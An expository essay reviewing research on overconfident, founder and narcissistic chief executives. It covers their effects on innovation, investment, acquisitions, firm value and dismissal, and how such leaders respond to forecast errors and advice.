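Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, used data from 1993 to 2003 and measured overconfidence by average option moneyness and by press descriptions. Companies with overconfident chief executives had more volatile share prices and spent more on research. They also obtained more patents and citations, even for a given amount of research spending, but only in innovative industries.

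Whether this gives boards a simple rule depends on what counts as innovative. Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh's *Internet Appendix for "Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?"* counts an industry as innovative in a given year if its patents receive more citations each than the median industry's. By this test, furniture makers were innovative in all eleven years and car repair and parking in ten, but chemicals and pharmaceuticals in only two. Hirshleifer and colleagues got similar results when they used citations per company instead, but that definition puts more than 80% of their observations in innovative industries. The safest conclusion is that overconfidence does little for innovation in industries that produce few influential patents.

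This is hard to reconcile with the earlier study by Galasso and Simcoe, which, according to CBS News, found that overconfident chief executives made more of a difference in low-margin industries such as textiles and clothing. Hirshleifer and colleagues count textiles as innovative in only three of the eleven years they studied, and clothing in only one. Both findings may be right, since they come from different periods, but a clothing company could not rely on either.

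Average moneyness rises with the share price, so Hirshleifer and colleagues also controlled for five years of past returns. This weakened the results for the option measure, although the link with patents and citations remained in innovative industries. The press measure held up better. They argue that this control is too strict, because the share price may rise when investors learn that a good innovator is taking over, and the control then removes part of the effect they want to measure. Among chief executives with at least five years in office, the results for the option measure were strong again.

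The link between overconfidence and volatile share prices is less secure. With the option measure, it disappeared when Hirshleifer and colleagues classified executives as overconfident only if they had kept options too long twice instead of once. It also disappeared when they measured volatility two years after overconfidence instead of one.

### Why a mistaken belief can help the owners

A chief executive whose job and savings depend on one company may turn down projects that its shareholders want. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 30% chance of returning $50 million. On average it returns $5 million more than it costs, so a shareholder with many other investments wants it, but the chief executive may refuse because there is a 70% chance she will have to explain a failure. *The Positive Role of Overconfidence and Optimism in Investment Policy* argues that risk-averse managers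 also delay the projects they do accept for longer than shareholders would like, and that overconfident managers delay less because they underestimate the risk.

The earlier example, in which investing *I* million dollars returns 20√*I* million, shows how the two errors can cancel out. The best investment is $100 million, for a net gain of $100 million. If the return is uncertain and the chief executive dislikes risk enough to treat each dollar of expected return as worth 80 cents, she will invest only $64 million. If she also overestimates the return, she will invest more.

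| How much she overestimates the return | What she invests | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $64m | $96m |
| 25% | $100m | $100m |
| 50% | $144m | $96m |
| 100% | $256m | $64m |
| 150% | $400m | nothing |

The chief executive's overconfidence exactly offsets her caution only when she overestimates returns by 25%. At 50% the company does no better than it would under an accurate but cautious chief executive, and beyond that it does worse. The right level depends on how cautious she is. A chief executive who values a dollar of expected return at 90 cents needs to overestimate by only 11%, and one who doesn't mind risk should not overestimate at all. A founder who cannot lose her job has less caution to offset, unless she worries about having her whole fortune in one company.

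Shareholders can also pay a cautious chief executive to take risks, for example with options. *When Do Optimistic CEOs Enhance Firm Value?* (Deshmukh, Goel and Howe, 2021) reviews a model by Gervais, Heaton and Odean in which this works only up to a point, because the more her pay depends on a risky result, the more she suffers from the risk. An overconfident manager underestimates the risk, so the company can persuade her to take it with weaker incentives.

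Theorists disagree about how carefully an overconfident manager will examine a project before approving it. Gervais and colleagues predict that she will examine it more carefully because she overestimates what risky projects can earn. Goel and Thakor's model of promotion predicts that she will spend too little on learning about it. If Goel and Thakor are right, overconfidence may correct a company's level of investment but make it worse at choosing projects.

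### Dismissal for too little and too much optimism

If moderate optimism is best for shareholders, a good board should be unhappy with chief executives at both extremes. *CEO optimism and forced turnover* (Campbell, Gallmeyer and colleagues, 2011) found that boards were more likely to force out chief executives with low or high optimism than those with moderate optimism. According to Li, in *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, the sample covered 3,352 chief executives between 1992 and 2006, and the pattern appeared only at companies with good corporate governance. That fits the theory, which assumes that the board acts for the shareholders.

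Dismissals are only indirect evidence about value. A board may dismiss a bold chief executive because a sensible gamble failed. Campbell and colleagues infer optimism from how executives handle their stock options, so a chief executive who cashes hers in early because she knows trouble is coming may look like a pessimist. If the board later dismisses her over that trouble, her apparent pessimism isn't the cause.

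Studies also disagree about the role of governance. *Overconfidence, Corporate Governance, and Global CEO Turnover (2013)* examined the world's 500 largest companies by revenue and found that overconfident chief executives faced a higher risk of dismissal across countries with very different governance. This result offers little reassurance about a controlling founder, whom a board cannot easily dismiss.

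### Do the gains exceed the losses?

Deshmukh and colleagues estimate that companies with optimistic chief executives are worth 17% to 23% more than others. They used American data from 1992 to 2012 and counted chief executives as optimistic if they had ever held an option more than 100% in the money. The difference was larger at companies with more competitors, riskier cash flow, higher research spending and more cash coming in.

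The losses on acquisitions that Malmendier and Tate measured are much smaller. If a chief executive makes one bid in each year with an acquisition, their figures imply that a Longholder's deals cost shareholders more than another chief executive's by about 0.13% of the company's value per year, or a little over 1% in ten years. If the true benefits were even a tenth of what Deshmukh and colleagues estimated, they would outweigh this loss.

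Such a large estimate is suspect, though, because a chief executive can meet this test only if the share price has doubled since she received the option. Deshmukh and colleagues try several ways around this problem. The most convincing is to classify chief executives by what they did with options at their previous employer, because the new company's share price cannot affect that. They report that many of their results still hold, which suggests at least part of the benefit is real.

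The 2010 version of the innovation study, by Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, found no sign that overconfidence reduced sales, return on assets or the company's market valuation. The published version went further, finding that overconfident chief executives were better at turning growth opportunities into company value, especially in innovative industries. *CEO confidence and stock returns (2016)* found better share returns under overconfident chief executives in both innovative and other industries, so researchers also disagree on where shareholders benefit.

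Studies also disagree about whether tighter oversight reduces the benefit. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 and new stock exchange rules made American companies strengthen their controls and add independent directors. Deshmukh and colleagues found that the extra value of companies with optimistic chief executives declined after these changes, and suggest that the rules may have held these executives back. By contrast, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* found that overconfident chief executives took fewer risks, made better acquisitions and ran more valuable companies after the reform, while those whose companies had already met the new standards did not change. That comparison makes the second finding easier to trust, because any general change in the economy should have affected both groups.

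More recent research considers directors' expertise as well as their power. Kraft, Dickler and Withers (2023) argue in *When do firms benefit from overconfident CEOs?* that overconfident chief executives are more likely to produce breakthroughs when their directors have experience of breakthroughs at other companies. The Strategic Management Society's *Overconfident CEOs are more apt to pursue breakthrough innovations* reports the researchers' warning that a powerful board without such expertise can do harm.

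### Costs and benefits to people outside the company

Studies that rely on patents and share prices may understate how much society gains from overconfidence, because these measure what a company invents and what it is worth to its owners. A new drug may benefit patients far more than shareholders, as Galasso points out in University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says*. Other companies can also learn from an overconfident leader's experiments, including the failed ones.

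Citation counts and share prices can also miss harm. If later patents often cite a company's patent on a chemical, the patent counts as a success even if the chemical turns out to poison people. The share price reflects the damage only if investors expect the company to pay for it through lawsuits, fines or lost sales. Even then, shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so the company's value does not reflect any harm beyond that.

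Very rare disasters may not appear in the data. Galasso and Simcoe had 3,648 yearly observations of companies. If each company had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, their sample would have about a 70% chance of containing none. Doubling that risk would still leave nearly a 50% chance, so a sample of this size could not show whether overconfident chief executives make such disasters more likely.

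## Founder chief executives compared with hired ones

Founders who run large American companies seem more overconfident than hired chief executives, and they spend more on research and equipment. It is less clear that they choose worse projects. Optimists are more likely to found a company, but a founder who still leads a large one years later has had many chances to become more realistic or lose the job.

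### Tweets, earnings calls, forecasts and options

Two earlier surveys found that founders were more confident than hired managers, but the founders' companies were on average no more than two years old. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, asked whether the difference persists in large companies. The difference might disappear because running a large company takes different skills from starting one, and boards may replace founders who don't learn to manage like professionals.

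Lee and colleagues compared founders with hired chief executives at companies in the S&P 1500, an American stock index, from 2008 to 2012. Founders appeared more overconfident on all four of the study's measures.

| Measure | How founders differed | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Personal tweets | Used substantially fewer negative words | They use Twitter to promote the company |
| Earnings calls | Used fewer negative words | They want to keep investors hopeful |
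| Earnings forecasts | More often forecast too much profit | They publish figures they don't believe |
| Stock options | Kept more options they could have exercised at a profit | The options add little risk to a founder's fortune |

Better company performance did not seem to explain the difference in tone. A wish to promote the company could still explain the first three results, but not why founders keep their stock options. The forecasts are probably the best evidence because Lee and colleagues could compare them with actual earnings, although other senior managers help prepare them. Lee and colleagues also treat optimism and overconfidence as the same thing.

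Founders and hired chief executives may become overconfident for different reasons. According to Outlook Business' *Disposable confidence*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study, founders are overconfident by temperament, while hired chief executives become so through past experience and the organisations they work in. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?*, which used a survey of Chinese chief executives, found that founders took more risks than hired executives, but that the difference was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board. This may be because holding both jobs makes hired executives bolder too.

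Lee and colleagues also report that investors seem unaware of founders' overconfidence. An investor aware of it would trust a founder's optimistic forecast less than a hired executive's. Outlook Business adds that investors' ignorance contributes to overvaluation. If so, shares in founder-run companies should tend to return less than buyers expect.

### Founders' spending, takeovers and share returns

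Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, studied 2,327 large American listed companies between 1992 and 2002, of which 361 had a founder as chief executive for at least part of that time. Equal investments in every founder-run company, starting in July 1993 and with the list updated each year, would have returned 16.3% a year through the end of 2002, compared with 10.0% for the market.

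Part of that gap reflects the kinds of companies founders run. Fahlenbrach first controlled for each company's size, its recent returns, its share price relative to book value, and how much its shares tended to move with the market, then tried stricter comparisons.

| Comparison | Extra return per year |
|---|---|
| After allowing for the four factors above | 8.3% |
| Same, without technology companies | 5.8% |
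| Same, with returns measured against each company's industry | 5.3% |
| Measured against the industry, with many other features of the company and chief executive taken into account | 4.4% |

The last figure is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 0.4% to 8.4% a year. Fahlenbrach could not find a reason for the extra return, such as profits that consistently beat those of comparable companies. He suggests that founders' growth strategies may have suited a long economic expansion and might do worse at other times. A smaller study he cites, of 47 founder-run companies between 1980 and 1991, found no overall effect.

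These returns are hard to reconcile with the idea that investors overvalue founders. Investors may have become too trusting after 2002, or they may take founders' forecasts too literally while underrating something else about founder-led companies.

Founders also invested more than their successors at the same company. They spent about 22% more on research and 38% more on buildings and equipment, although the second figure was significant only at the 10% level. Lasting differences between companies can't explain these gaps, because the comparison is within each company, but founders may tend to leave when growth slows, when any chief executive might cut spending.

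Fahlenbrach tried to deal with this by using two facts that help predict whether a founder is still in charge but shouldn't depend on recent results: whether the company bore a founder's name when it first sold shares to the public, and whether it was founded before 1940, in which case he assumed its founders were dead. One version of this method implies that founders invest an extra 15.5% of the company's assets in buildings and equipment each year, which is hard to believe when the average company invests 6.2%. The calculation does not control for the company's age, and a company founded before 1940 may invest less because it is old. The comparison with successors is more credible.

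Fahlenbrach's estimates imply that founders bought about 46% more companies in their own industry than hired chief executives did, and hardly any more outside it. Both groups spent about the same in total, relative to the size of their companies, so founders' typical purchase was smaller. Bids by the chief executives whom Malmendier and Tate class as Longholders cost their shareholders money on average, but the market reacted slightly positively to founders' bids. That reaction was not statistically significant once Fahlenbrach controlled for other features of the deals.

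Founders may make better acquisitions because they know their industry and own more of the company. However, 60% of their purchases were private companies, compared with 49% for hired chief executives, and buyers' shares generally react better to purchases of private companies than of listed ones.

Studies conflict on whether founder-run companies do better. *Til Death Do Us Part* (Fitzgerald, 2022) lists studies on both sides. Those that find founders doing worse attribute this to poor management skills or to founders using their secure position to benefit themselves.

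### The founders who are missing from the data

Studies of large listed companies leave out most of the founders who failed, which makes founders look better than they are. Suppose 1,000 founders each spend $10 million on a plan that has a 5% chance of producing a company worth $150 million and otherwise produces nothing. The plan is a bad one, because the average result is worth $7.5 million, less than the $10 million spent. About fifty founders succeed and sell shares to the public. A researcher who studies listed companies will see these founders, who each turned $10 million into $150 million, but not the roughly 950 who lost their $10 million.

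This problem, known as survivorship bias, strongly affects comparisons of company value, because the value of a founder-run company includes the lucky bets that got it listed. It affects later share returns much less, because someone who bought the shares in 1993 paid a price that already reflected the founder's past success. Fahlenbrach also chose each year's companies using only information that was public at the time, and he counted the losses on companies that later left the stock market.

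Founders can also drop out of the data after their companies list. Of the 372 founder chief executives in Fahlenbrach's sample, 123 handed over to a non-founder, 71 left when their company merged or was bought, and 14 ran companies that the stock exchange delisted. At the end, 153 were still in charge. If founders tend to leave when results are poor, those who stay will look better than founders in general.

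### What happens when a founder dies

Founders can die suddenly whether their companies are doing well or badly, so researchers can use these deaths to separate a founder's influence from the reasons founders usually leave. Lee, Kim and Bae's *Founder CEOs and innovation* examines American listed companies whose chief executives died suddenly between 1979 and 2002. When a hired chief executive replaced a founder, the company's citation-weighted patents fell by 43.8%, even after allowing for research spending.

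These companies had about 78% more citation-weighted patents under their founders. Galasso and Simcoe's strictest comparison found a gap of only 28% between overconfident chief executives and others. The samples differ, but overconfidence alone probably does not explain why founders' companies patent more. Some of the fall in patenting after a founder dies may come from the death itself. Hong Kong Baptist University's *From the iPad and the iPhone to a… watch. What happened?* explains that inventors often then leave for more innovative companies. Companies might lose fewer of them in a planned handover.

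Young companies can suffer even more when an entrepreneur dies. Becker and Hvide (2022) studied nearly 1,500 such deaths in Norway. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, they used tax records on 73,000 companies and counted anyone who owned at least 10% of a company at the start as an entrepreneur. Small start-ups often closed after the death, while sales at larger ones fell by about 60% on average.

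*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015), a paper that was later revised, matches each of 205 companies whose majority owner died with a similar company that started in the same year and whose owner lived. The two groups performed alike until the year before the death. Afterwards, the companies that had lost their owner were twice as likely to go bankrupt, and they showed no sign of recovery even four or five years later.

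Because any company might struggle after losing its leader unexpectedly, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of founders who were chief executives with the deaths of hired chief executives. The founders' deaths harmed companies much more. But the typical company in the earlier version began with about three employees. A business that small may depend on its owner's customers, skills and long hours, so an overconfident founder could be just as hard to replace as one with good judgment. Its collapse therefore does not show that the owner judged risks well.

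Share prices give an idea of how investors rate a leader's judgement. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) examined 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. Over the four days around the announcement, the company's shares fell by about 1% on average relative to the market, a change that could easily be due to chance. The reaction to founders' deaths differed greatly by age. Shares fell by 5.9% when the founder was in the youngest third of the chief executives (under 59) and rose by 7.0% when the founder was in the oldest third (over 65).

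Investors' reactions to the deaths predicted company failures fairly well. In the next three years, the companies whose shares had reacted worst failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, while those whose shares had reacted best failed 5.7 points less often. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders may have more control, or be harder to remove, which would magnify the effects of both high and low ability. With only 152 deaths, each age group must have included few founders, so the exact figures are uncertain. Investors may also have hoped that an old founder's death would make it easier to sell the company.

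Studying founders who died in office only partly solves the survivorship problem. Death removes founders regardless of recent results, but only those still running a company can die in office. The studies therefore show what founders who lasted in the job contributed, and can't be used to estimate how a typical founder would have performed.

### Keeping control or building value

Founders of young companies often have to give up some control to attract the money and managers they need. A founder who takes no outside money might end up with 80% of a company worth $5 million, or $4 million. One who lets investors choose the board and hire a new chief executive might end up with 15% of a company worth $100 million, or $15 million. Noam Wasserman found evidence of this trade-off in a study of several thousand American start-ups, which were worth less when the founder still controlled the board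 or was still chief executive.

This does not prove that founder control reduced their value. Some founders may have stayed in control only because no good investor or manager wanted to join them. An overconfident founder may also see no trade-off, because she expects the company to be worth more under her than under anyone else.

Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, found that replacing founders improved start-ups' performance. Start-ups that replace a founder do worse than those that don't, but investors are more likely to replace the founder of a company that is already in trouble. To isolate the effect of replacement, Ewens and Marx used changes that 14 American states made to their laws on non-compete agreements, contracts that stop employees from joining a rival. These changes affected how easily start-ups could hire outside executives but had little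 to do with how any particular start-up was doing.

This is compatible with the Norwegian results because investors can choose which founders to replace and when, whereas deaths remove good and bad founders alike and leave companies no time to find a successor. Investors' power to choose appears to be valuable, at least in start-ups backed by venture capital.

Most of the founders in Fahlenbrach's study could not have blocked their own replacement with their votes alone. The median founder owned 6.7% of the company's shares, and fewer than one in seven owned more than a quarter. Even if founders' shares had carried ten votes and everyone else's one, the median founder would have had about 42% of the votes. The good average returns therefore come mostly from founders whom other shareholders could outvote. They are weak evidence about controlling founders, particularly once the company is old.

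It is fairly well established that founders who run large American companies are more optimistic and spend more than hired chief executives, but it is less clear whether they are worse at judging risk. Their profit forecasts were too high, but investors did not react badly to their acquisitions, and their shareholders did well in the 1990s. Their companies' share prices had an average annual volatility of about 50%, compared with 38% at other companies, but bold plans would cause larger swings whether the founder had judged the odds well or badly.

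## Narcissistic chief executives and erratic strategy

A chief executive may choose a bold plan because she overrates it or because people will notice it. Suppose she can spend $500 million on either a new warehouse system that she expects to earn $60 million a year or a takeover that she expects to earn $50 million a year. If she is overconfident but indifferent to praise, she will choose the warehouses, even if both her estimates are too high. If she is narcissistic, she also needs other people to keep confirming her high opinion of herself. The takeover will put her in the newspapers, so she may choose it even though she expects it to earn less. Narcissism should make her decisions more dramatic than confidence alone would, and more dependent on who is watching.

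### Photographs, press releases and pay

Psychologists usually measure narcissism with a questionnaire, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory. Few chief executives of listed companies would answer it, and those who did would have reason to hide their narcissism, as the American Management Association's *The Chief Egotistical Officer* (2019) explains. In *It's All about Me* (2007), Chatterjee and Hambrick instead looked for signs of narcissism in public records.

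| Sign | How they scored it |
|---|---|
| Photograph in the annual report | 4 points if she appeared alone on more than half a page, 3 if alone but smaller, 2 if with colleagues, 1 if there was no photograph |
| Press releases | How often the company named her, divided by how often it named its other top executives |
| Interviews | How often she used words such as "I" and "my" |
| Cash pay | Her salary and bonus, divided by those of the second-highest-paid executive |
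| Other pay | The same comparison for shares, options and deferred income |

*It's All about Me* covers 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. Chatterjee and Hambrick scored each executive's narcissism using data from their second and third years in the job, then compared the score with what the company did afterwards, so the later results cannot have caused the score.

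The more narcissistic chief executives changed their companies' strategies more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies' best results were further above the industry average and their worst were further below it, and their profits varied more from year to year. On average, though, their companies performed no better or worse than others.

The finding about averages is not very precise. In a later, overlapping sample of computer companies, annual share returns relative to the industry had a standard deviation of 51 percentage points. If half of the 111 chief executives counted as narcissistic and each had about four years of results, the two groups' average returns could easily differ by five points a year by chance. A real gap of that size, in either direction, would probably have gone undetected.

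The choice of industry matters too. Computing ought to suit bold leaders because its technology changes quickly. According to the American Management Association, Chatterjee and Hambrick thought narcissists might do worse than others in more stable industries.

### Results and praise

Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011), in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, tested the prediction that chief executives who crave praise respond more to it than to profits. They studied 152 heads of computer companies, adding up each company's spending on research, equipment and acquisitions and comparing it with the previous year's results and press coverage. Two raters scored every article that judged the chief executive, from −2 (very critical) to +2 (wholly favourable).

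Less narcissistic chief executives spent more after a good year and less after a bad one. Highly narcissistic ones reacted much less to results, but they increased their spending far more than other chief executives did in response to favourable articles.

A second test used 131 acquisitions between 2001 and 2008. The table shows the average premium over the target's market price, adjusted for the acquirer's size, its total press coverage and other differences.

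| Buyer's chief executive | No recent praise | One highly favourable article |
|---|---|---|
| Less narcissistic | 28% | 35% |
| Highly narcissistic | 29% | 43% |

For a target with a market value of $1 billion, one flattering article was associated with an extra $70 million paid by less narcissistic chief executives and an extra $140 million paid by highly narcissistic ones. In this test, however, the two groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to their own companies' recent share returns.

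In their older study of takeover premiums, Hayward and Hambrick treated press praise and a chief executive's self-importance as separate sources of the same hubris. The two appear to work together in the newer figures, where narcissists who had received no praise paid about the same as everyone else. Narcissism alone did not predict higher overall spending either, and Chatterjee and Hambrick conclude that narcissists are not constantly extreme risk takers. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier finding that narcissists buy more companies, unless narcissists pay for the acquisitions by spending less on research and equipment.

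A narcissist who is planning a takeover is probably especially likely to court journalists first, so praise may not be the cause. Chatterjee and Hambrick also could not test how narcissists react to criticism, because fewer than 2% of the yearly press scores were negative. They suggest a narcissist might take large risks to prove her critics wrong.

If the first test is right, boards cannot rely on a bad year to make a narcissistic chief executive more cautious. Most chief executives cut back on their own when results are poor, but someone else may have to insist that a narcissist do so.

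### When the audience is watching biotechnology

The rise of biotechnology let researchers study how public attention affects a narcissistic chief executive's choice of technology. Established drug companies mostly made medicines by chemical synthesis, but from the late 1970s new companies began to make them with genetically altered cells. Established companies that moved into this field needed skills they did not have. In *CEO Narcissism, Audience Engagement, and Organizational Adoption of Technological Discontinuities* (2013), Wolf-Christian Gerstner and colleagues examined how these companies responded. According to The Jakarta Post (2011), they studied 78 chief executives at 33 major American drug companies between 1980 and 2008, and judged narcissism by photographs, press releases and pay.

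Gerstner and colleagues found that highly narcissistic chief executives were nearly three times as likely as the least narcissistic to take bold steps into biotechnology, such as buying a biotechnology company, when media interest in the field was high. When interest was low, they were no more likely to do so (The Conference Board, 2013).

Media interest in a technology often rises because its prospects have improved, which gives every company a reason to invest. But less narcissistic chief executives read the same news, so better prospects alone do not explain why more narcissistic ones responded differently.

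Gerstner, Koenig and colleagues (2015) corrected the statistics in *CEO narcissism, audience engagement, and organizational adoption of technological discontinuities*, acknowledging that some of their variables duplicated others. For example, they had included a separate marker for almost every year alongside a measure of media interest that had only one value per year. Their software had dropped the surplus variables automatically. The main finding comes from comparing narcissistic and other chief executives within the same year, so the duplication did not affect it, and the results held when they removed the surplus variables themselves. Retraction Watch, in *Paper on narcissistic CEOs earns big correction*, agrees that the main idea survives.

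Gerstner does not think narcissists make better or worse chief executives. In *Even lovers CEOs frequently invest in breakthrough technologies*, he says they can overcome a company's inertia, which might save the company if the new technology is superior. But the study measured how boldly companies adopted biotechnology, and a company can also rush into a technology that turns out to be worse. This can happen when a narcissistic chief executive acts on media excitement that proves mistaken.

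### How narcissists treat their boards

Directors often know how other companies have handled similar problems because they sit on several boards. Research on 300 large American companies between 1997 and 2006, described by INSEAD Knowledge, found that narcissistic chief executives tended to copy strategies from companies where they had worked, and were less likely to follow those their fellow directors had seen elsewhere. The most narcissistic may even have done the opposite of what those directors had seen, to show that they knew better.

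Dolan (2024), in *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk-taking*, describes a study in which narcissistic chief executives steered board discussions towards risk-taking, particularly when they also chaired the board. Chatterjee and Pollock, in *Master of puppets*, argue that narcissists seek out prestigious directors, whose company brings them acclaim, but hire younger and less experienced managers who will defer to them. The paper does not test this theory. If it is correct, a narcissist's board could look impressive while the managers who know most about the company's problems are the least willing to contradict the chief executive.

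### What the index measures

Other people produce much of the evidence in Chatterjee and Hambrick's narcissism index, so it may not reflect the chief executive's own personality. Communications staff may choose the photographs and write the press releases. Boards set pay and may give more to a powerful chief executive, whatever her personality. A vain founder with a fortune in shares would score very low on cash pay if he took a salary of one dollar.

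Chatterjee and Hambrick answered some of these objections. Consultants on communications and pay told them that chief executives have considerable control over all of these things. Chief executives who moved to another company kept similar scores, while the scores of successive chief executives at the same company had little in common. The index was also not significantly related to whether the chief executive chaired the board, had founded the company or owned a lot of its shares, which counts against the idea that it merely measures power.

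The narcissism index was related to whether the company had hired its chief executive from outside. Companies often pay more to attract an outsider and give her more publicity, so the index may partly reflect how she got the job. The correlations between the photograph, press and pay scores were only 0.29 to 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for only 38.5% of their variation. By 2011 Chatterjee and Hambrick had dropped the count of "I" and "my" in interviews, because companies had begun to script interviews more tightly and the count no longer matched the other signs.

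The study's best evidence for its narcissism index is a comparison with ratings of 40 of the chief executives by experienced securities analysts. The correlation was 0.82, which is very high for a personality measure. But analysts know chief executives largely through their public appearances, so they might rate a heavily publicized one as more narcissistic than she is.

Other methods avoid some of these problems but have their own. Researchers can give executives a questionnaire, but those who agree to take part may be unusual. Trained raters can judge how executives behave in videos of interviews without needing their cooperation, though the executives may have rehearsed. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge et al., 2024) uses LinkedIn profiles, which also cover the managers below the chief executive. Executives probably have more say over their profiles than over annual reports,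 but an assistant can write a profile. *Making CEO Narcissism Research Great* (Cragun, Olsen and Wright, 2019) identifies five methods in all and concludes that the findings are mixed and may depend on the method used.

### Combining the studies

*Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, from Prague University of Economics and Business, describes a meta-analysis in which Honsová, Kubíček and Pauknerová combined the results of 124 studies. They could not determine whether narcissistic chief executives help or harm company performance. Studies that used questionnaires often found a weak or even negative link between narcissism and performance, while those that used other people's ratings found a small positive one. Honsová says the disagreement may come from poor measures as much as from real differences between companies.

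Kraft (2022) combined 68 studies in *The Double-Edged Sword of CEO Narcissism* and offered another reason for the weak average. Narcissists seem to benefit their companies by encouraging innovation, but their other actions probably cancel out the gain. By contrast, Miao, Coombs and colleagues (2025) found in *CEO overconfidence and firm performance* that companies with overconfident chief executives did better on average. Part of that difference may come from the option measures' bias towards companies whose shares have risen.

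*Narcissism and Leadership* (2015), which covers leaders in general, found that narcissistic leaders rated themselves as more effective, but their subordinates and peers did not. This is a reason to be cautious about narcissists' self-ratings. The analysis also found signs that moderately narcissistic leaders did best, so a simple average could hide both a benefit and a harm.

### Who can ignore the spread

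An investor who owns shares in many companies has little reason to mind erratic results if the average stays the same. Suppose she puts $1 million into each of 100 companies. After a year, a stake in a steady company is equally likely to be worth $1 million or $1.2 million, and a stake in an erratic one $0.5 million or $1.7 million. Both average $1.1 million. If the companies' results are independent, a portfolio of 100 steady companies will usually be worth between $108 million and $112 million, and one of 100 erratic companies between $98 million and $122 million. About half of the erratic companies will lose half their value, but she has only about a 4% chance of ending up with less than she put in.

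The biotechnology study gives her some reason to doubt that the companies' results are independent. If narcissistic chief executives all move into whatever technology the media are excited about, many of their companies may fail together. In the extreme case, where all 100 companies rise or fall together, she has an even chance of losing half her money.

Employees, suppliers and neighbours cannot spread their risk in this way, since an employee usually has one job and a town may have one large factory. Some of their losses can be reversed, because a sacked worker may find another job and a company that survives a terrible year can recover. But if an erratic chemical company releases a poison that kills a thousand people nearby, a good year at the other 99 companies does not help the victims.

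For people who live near a hazardous plant, the worst year matters far more than the average one. Chatterjee and Hambrick found that companies run by narcissists had worse bad years, but they measured financial results, not accidents. Although nobody has shown that narcissistic chief executives cause more disasters, the lack of an effect on average profits is no reason to think they don't.

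## How overconfident leaders treat warnings

An overconfident chief executive can still avoid disaster if she changes her mind when results or colleagues show that she is wrong. Several studies suggest that overconfident leaders change their minds less than others do in this situation, and experiments suggest that power makes people less willing to listen. A leader who at first sincerely misjudges a problem may also later hide it.

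### Forecasts after a miss

Chief executives who publish profit forecasts later learn exactly how wrong they were, so forecasts can show whether overconfident executives learn from their errors. Chen, Crossland and Luo (2015) tested this in *Making the same mistake all over again*, which followed more than 300 chief executives over 15 years. They judged overconfidence from press coverage, the valuable stock options an executive had kept, and recent success. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Your Firm Afford an Overconfident CEO?*, which Chen wrote, the more overconfident executives paid less attention to their past errors, and their forecasts improved significantly less.

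The difference was greater for forecasts made long before the end of the financial year. Chen's explanation is that a lot can happen in the meantime, so an overconfident executive can more easily blame a miss on events. This is plausible, because bad luck alone should narrow the gap between the two groups. Early forecasts miss more often through bad luck, which should leave everyone with less to learn from them.

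Less confident executives were more likely than overconfident ones to stop publishing forecasts after a large error, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. If those who stopped were the least likely to improve, the less confident executives who remained would seem to learn faster than the whole group would have.

CEO Monthly's *Toxic Confidence* reports a similar finding from Vienna University of Economics and Business: overconfident chief executives reacted much less than others to their companies' results, especially bad ones. Chen also expects them to be slower to investigate accidents and misconduct, but the forecasting study didn't test that.

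### Ranges that stay too narrow

Pride may stop a chief executive from learning from a bad profit forecast, but people can be slow to learn even when their pride isn't at stake. Finance chiefs do not control the American stock market, so a wrong prediction about it is weak evidence that they do their jobs badly. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the Duke University survey of finance chiefs to 2017 and tracked individuals who answered it repeatedly.

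The finance chiefs' 14,800 predictions of the market's return over the next year averaged 5.0%, the same as the average actual return. But their 80% confidence ranges contained the actual return only 31.5% of the time, and only 24% of the time in the surveys from late 2011 onwards. The ranges averaged about 14 percentage points wide, while a range containing 80% of yearly returns since 1950 would be about 41 points wide.

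Finance chiefs whose range had missed the actual return widened their next one by about 2 points on average, from a starting width of 12.3 points. They widened it by 3 points after their first miss and by less after each later one, until the ninth miss made no difference. If the increases shrank steadily from 3 points to zero, a finance chief who started at 12.3 points would have a range of about 26 points after nine misses, still far short of 41. This assumes that she never narrows it, but finance chiefs whose range had contained the return narrowed their next one by 5.6 points on average.

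Some of this small correction may be due to chance. If the width of a finance chief's ranges varies at random, an unusually narrow range is more likely to miss the actual return, and her next one will probably be wider even if she has learned nothing. Likewise, an unusually wide range is more likely to contain the return, and the next one will probably be narrower.

Boutros and colleagues find that their results broadly match what we would expect from someone who revises her beliefs sensibly but starts out much too sure of them. If she is certain that the market is calm, for example, she will treat a crash as a freak event. Forecasters whose early ranges were the least accurate widened them by only 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for the most accurate.

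### Power and advice

A leader can also learn from other people, if she gives their views any weight. Psychologists measure this by asking someone for an estimate, showing them another person's estimate and letting them revise their own. The weight on advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a chief executive thinks a factory will cost $100 million and an engineer tells her it will cost $140 million. If she changes her estimate to $110 million, she has given the advice a weight of 0.25. If the two are equally well informed, she should usually take the average, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

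In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) asked 254 adults to guess the value of coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power, some about a time they lacked it, and some about their recent meals. Those who recalled having power gave another person's estimates a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who recalled lacking it and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals. They were also more confident in their first guesses, though these were no more accurate, and this confidence partly explained why they gave the other person's estimates less weight.

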